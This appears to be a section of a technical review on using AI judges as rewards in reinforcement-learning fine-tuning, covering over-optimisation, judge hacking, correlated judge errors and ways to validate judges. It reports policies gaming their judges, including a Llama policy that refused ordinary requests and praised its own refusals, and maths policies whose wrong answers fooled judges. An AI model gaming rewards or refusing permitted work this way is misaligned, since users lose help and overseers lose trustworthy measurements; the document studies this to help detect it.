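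A length rule can also penalise answers for being too short. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which trains models to imitate users, sets an acceptable range around the length of the real user's message. The penalty grows with the distance outside this range, up to a cap, and is heavier for messages that are too short than for those that are too long. Such a rule would discourage a one-line refusal of a harmless prompt if the reference were a full answer. The reference for a harmful prompt would have to be a refusal, or the rule would penalise the policy for refusing correctly.

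AlphaAlign's reward suggests a simpler approach. It already identifies refusals and gives them no helpfulness reward, so a developer could apply length control only to the helpfulness reward of the remaining answers. The penalty for refusing a harmless request would not depend on the refusal's length. To check this, a developer would need to train with and without length control and compare refusal rates on harmless prompts.

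## Checking the judge before and during training

A developer can easily see when a policy starts exploiting a judge's preference for length by counting tokens. Other exploits are harder to detect because they raise the judge's score just as a real improvement would. Over-optimisation occurs when the judge's score keeps rising while quality, measured some other way, stalls or falls.

### The score rises and quality falls

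Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its preferences served as training labels for smaller reward models, and PPO then trained a policy on the scores of one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising during training. The large model's score, called the gold score, rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

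$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The peak is at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1), and the score is back at its starting level at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β*). The policy therefore loses its entire gain once *d* is 2.7 times as large as at the peak, or once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

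Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty only acted like early stopping, since it didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance.

Random errors in the judge can't fully explain this pattern. If a judge's score is quality plus random noise, training partly selects answers that the judge happened to overrate. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a two-point rise in the score means a one-point rise in expected quality. Quality then rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. A fall suggests that the judge systematically overrates certain kinds of answers and that the model has learned to produce them.

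*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with language models as judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It rated answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its ratings. These models then supplied the reward for GRPO. The table shows how well some of them agreed with the gold judge before policy training (100 is perfect agreement) and how the policies' gold scores changed.

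| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

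A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict the outcome. The 4B judge agreed least, yet the gold scores of policies trained with it kept rising. The training judges' own scores approached the maximum in almost every run.

The rising gold scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request, such as one for an essay on personal habits, and added text describing the refusal as correct. The policy had learned to produce answers that both the training judge and the gold judge wrongly scored highly.

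Maths problems avoid this difficulty because they have known answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school maths problems with a judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 200 problems not used in training.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
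|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Wang does not call this over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense, because accuracy never clearly rose before it fell. The judges had accepted some wrong answers from the start, and training made such answers more common.

Testing a judge on the policy's own answers before training gives some warning of how badly the judge will be fooled. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges that better separated right from wrong answers at the start were fooled less badly later (rank correlation −0.69). But a separate test of whether such measurements could predict the outcome for new judges was inconclusive.

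### Flattery, formatting and self-praise

In their survey, Wang and colleagues list length, flattery and formatting among the surface features that policies exploit. Examples include PaLM 2's habit of formatting answers as lists and the smiley faces in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiments.

Liu and colleagues' Llama policy learned to praise its own answer rather than flatter the user. This also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. They changed the gold judge's instructions to target the self-praise, but the judge still failed to detect it.

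Counting refusals would probably have exposed this policy. The published example opens with "I cannot", one of the phrases in AlphaAlign's refusal check, so AlphaAlign would have given it no helpfulness reward. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on the same prompts by using invented requirements and self-praise, which a refusal count might miss.

### What a normalised reward hides

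Suppose a judge scores four cover letters 1, 2, 2 and 3 at the start of training, and scores four later letters 6, 7, 7 and 8. Group normalisation gives both sets advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Both sets average zero, so a chart of the average normalised reward is flat even though the judge's scores rose by five points. It would also be flat if the scores had fallen by five points.

AlphaAlign's clipped reward hides progress in the same way. Win rates within a group do too, because every comparison has one winner and the average is therefore always 50%. Liu and colleagues instead tracked progress by using their pairwise judge to compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

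A developer can log the following measurements alongside the reward:

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Average raw score | Whether the judge rates the answers higher than before, or is near the top of its scale |
| Spread of raw scores within groups, and the share of groups that tie | Whether normalisation is amplifying tiny differences |
| Average length | Padding, or answers that have become too short |
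| Refusal rate, separately for harmful and harmless prompts | Over-refusal |
| Score from a judge not used in training | Exploits that work only on the training judge |
| Accuracy on tests with known answers | Lost abilities that judges overlook |

The raw score rises both when answers improve and when the model exploits the judge. A more useful warning sign is a growing gap between the raw score and the score from a judge kept out of training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a stronger model as its held-out judge. It also tracks how many pairs of answers within a group have equal rewards, and how many groups have equal rewards for all their answers.

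Developers should run these checks on fixed prompts that are not in the training set, and sample answers the same way each time. Wang's experiments show that the training answers can easily mislead. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy had risen by 23 percentage points on randomly sampled answers, but by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when the policy always chose its most likely next token. Training had mostly made the random samples more like the answers the policy already favoured.

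### Four stages for validating a judge

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for testing a safety judge before and during training. They applied it mainly to Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text. The questions include whether a response is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

Some systems trust a cheap judge like this when it is confident and send only uncertain cases to a stronger one. If *p* is the probability of harm, confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. A harmful response that the cheap judge confidently passes never reaches the stronger judge, so the procedure concentrates on these misses. It has four stages:

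1. Before training, the developer fixes the wording of the questions and the confidence threshold. The threshold is the lowest one at which at least 95% of confident verdicts are correct. For Jev, this was 0.93, based on 100 labelled responses.
2. The developer compares the judge with human labels to see which kinds of error it makes. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one.
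3. During training, two other judges look for harmful responses that the training judge confidently passed. These judges have no effect on the reward. If such responses become significantly rarer among all responses to harmful prompts, the judge passes. If they become significantly more common, it fails. Unclear cases go to the last stage.
4. People check a sample of responses from late in training.

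The third stage needs a carefully chosen denominator. In one Llama run, confidently passed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts, but rose from 14.3% to 18.1% as a share of the remaining harm. Training had reduced both the harm Jev could detect and the harm it missed, but the detectable harm fell faster. Of the 11 runs that used Jev's probability without another judge, seven passed this stage and four were unclear. The human check covered only two of the unclear runs.

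Jev passed some responses that the main reference judge flagged as harmful, and people rated only 13.3% of these as harmful. The two annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, so the true rate is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance. They drew the other criteria from the same experiments they used to illustrate the procedure, so it still needs a test on new judges. The procedure is cheap. When a new version of Jev came out, rescoring all 4,324 test responses cost $0.14.

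### The rewards in the Jev experiments

Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, with eight responses to each prompt. They compared six rewards for harmful prompts:

| Condition | Reward on harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − Jev's probability of harm |
| Yes/no | 1 if that probability is below 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Probability with delegation | As in the first row, but GPT-4o-mini decides uncertain cases |
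| Language-model verdict | GPT-4o-mini gives every response 0 or 1 |
| Probability plus helpfulness | As in the first row |
| WildGuard | 1 − the probability of harm from WildGuard, an open safety classifier |

On the other prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the response was a refusal, except in the condition with helpfulness. There it was

$$R = \frac{E[h]}{4} - p_{\text{refusal}}$$

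where *E*[*h*] is Jev's expected rating on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Dividing by 4 puts helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, so a certain refusal costs as much as the whole range of helpfulness is worth. A clear refusal can't earn more than 0, and a clear attempt to answer can't earn less.

The helpfulness term also lets GRPO reward more helpful answers when no response is a refusal. Suppose four answers to a harmless prompt have refusal probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and expected helpfulness ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without the helpfulness term, the advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, so training penalises the most helpful answer because of a trivial difference in refusal probability. With the term, they are −1.35, −0.43, +0.45 and +1.33.

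### What the helpfulness term changed

The table shows the results at the final checkpoint. Each trained condition has two figures because Lee and colleagues ran it with two random seeds. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. The AlpacaEval figure is the win rate against the starting model, so 50% means no change.

| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | AlpacaEval |
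|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 6.8%, 8.0% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 10.0%, 20.8% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, plus helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 24.4%, 10.4% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

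The helpfulness term raised the AlpacaEval win rate substantially in all four comparisons. With the term, Llama ended up better than its starting model, while Qwen remained slightly worse. The models trained without the term gave shorter answers, so some of the improvement over them could come from length. But length doesn't explain why Llama beat its starting model, because its answers averaged 307 to 316 tokens with the term, compared with 444 before training.

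Lee and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the AlpacaEval judge, the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to deceive. Lee and colleagues did not use it to supply the reward, which makes the same exploit less likely, but they did not check its verdicts against human judgments.

The term did not reliably reduce over-refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, policies refused more often with it in three of the four comparisons and much less often in the fourth. A higher helpfulness score therefore doesn't mean that a policy has stopped refusing harmless requests that look dangerous, even when the reward penalises refusals directly.

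Llama's attack success rate was at most 3.3% at the final checkpoint, but 100 steps earlier it was 11.0% in one of the two runs. Lee and colleagues advise developers to evaluate several checkpoints, because results often varied more within a run than between conditions.

### Probabilities and yes/no rewards

Suppose four responses to a harmful prompt have harm probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. The yes/no reward gives each of them 1, so GRPO learns nothing from them. The probability reward gives them 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98, and training favours the last two.

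On Llama, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards under the yes/no condition, against 75% and 70% in the two probability runs. The harm that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two yes/no runs, enough to fail the third stage. Attack success on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark might have accepted the reward.

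Lee and colleagues also note that when yes/no rewards did differ within a group, their standard deviation was about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for probabilities. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The evidence favouring probabilities comes only from Llama, since Lee and colleagues did not run the yes/no condition on Qwen. One of the two Llama runs with the probability reward had an attack success rate of 15.3%, hardly better than the yes/no runs.

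### Why a second judge can repeat the first one's mistakes

In the Jev experiments, Jev confidently passed ten responses that people labelled harmful. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of them, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged the same one and no others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also found that language-model judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors on other tasks. Some of the ten may not be errors, because the two annotators in Lee and colleagues' sample never both labelled a confidently passed response as harmful.

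Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors on answer pairs with a known winner. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much statistical evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, and the three were worth 1.4.

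Those three judges were wrong about 8% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a second judge would also be wrong in 8% of the cases where the first was wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, it would be wrong in about 60% of them.

Using a judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually accurate. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between Google's models. It was only 0.07 between frontier and small open models. A small judge can therefore add independent evidence, though its verdicts are less accurate.

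The choice of reference judge changed one of the results in the Jev study. When WildGuard supplied the reward, confidently passed harm showed no significant change under one reference judge but rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of the two runs under the other.

### What HIPO's cross-check shows

In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to help the user while obeying the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored each response from 0 to 1 for obedience to the system prompt and, separately, for usefulness to the user. To check that the trained models had not merely learned DeepSeek's preferences, Chen and colleagues had three other judge models rescore their smallest trained model's responses.

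| Judge | System prompt obedience, before → after | Usefulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (training judge) | 0.575 → 0.711 | 0.302 → 0.526 |
| Claude | 0.301 → 0.489 | 0.233 → 0.487 |
| GPT-4o | 0.531 → 0.690 | 0.163 → 0.389 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.399 → 0.580 | 0.207 → 0.438 |

The gains are at least as large under the other three judges as under DeepSeek, which is good evidence that they don't depend on a quirk of DeepSeek alone.

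The absolute scores agree much less. HIPO trains the policy to reach an average obedience of at least 0.7, and only DeepSeek's score is above that. Whether the policy meets the requirement therefore depends on which model does the scoring.

The cross-check also raises doubts about a comparison model trained only on DeepSeek's obedience score. Chen and colleagues write that this model consistently has the highest obedience, but in their figures it ranks first only when DeepSeek is the judge, with 0.745 to HIPO's 0.711. GPT-4o gives it 0.572 and HIPO 0.690, and Claude and Qwen-Plus also rank another model first. Part of what the comparison model learned may therefore have been specific to DeepSeek.

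Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that their judging method is "robust and unbiased". All four judges used the same instructions, so a flaw in those instructions could affect every score, and the judges may also share preferences that people don't have. The policy that refused to write essays would have looked good in a similar check, since both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 gave it high scores. Liu and colleagues found the problem only by reading the policy's answers.
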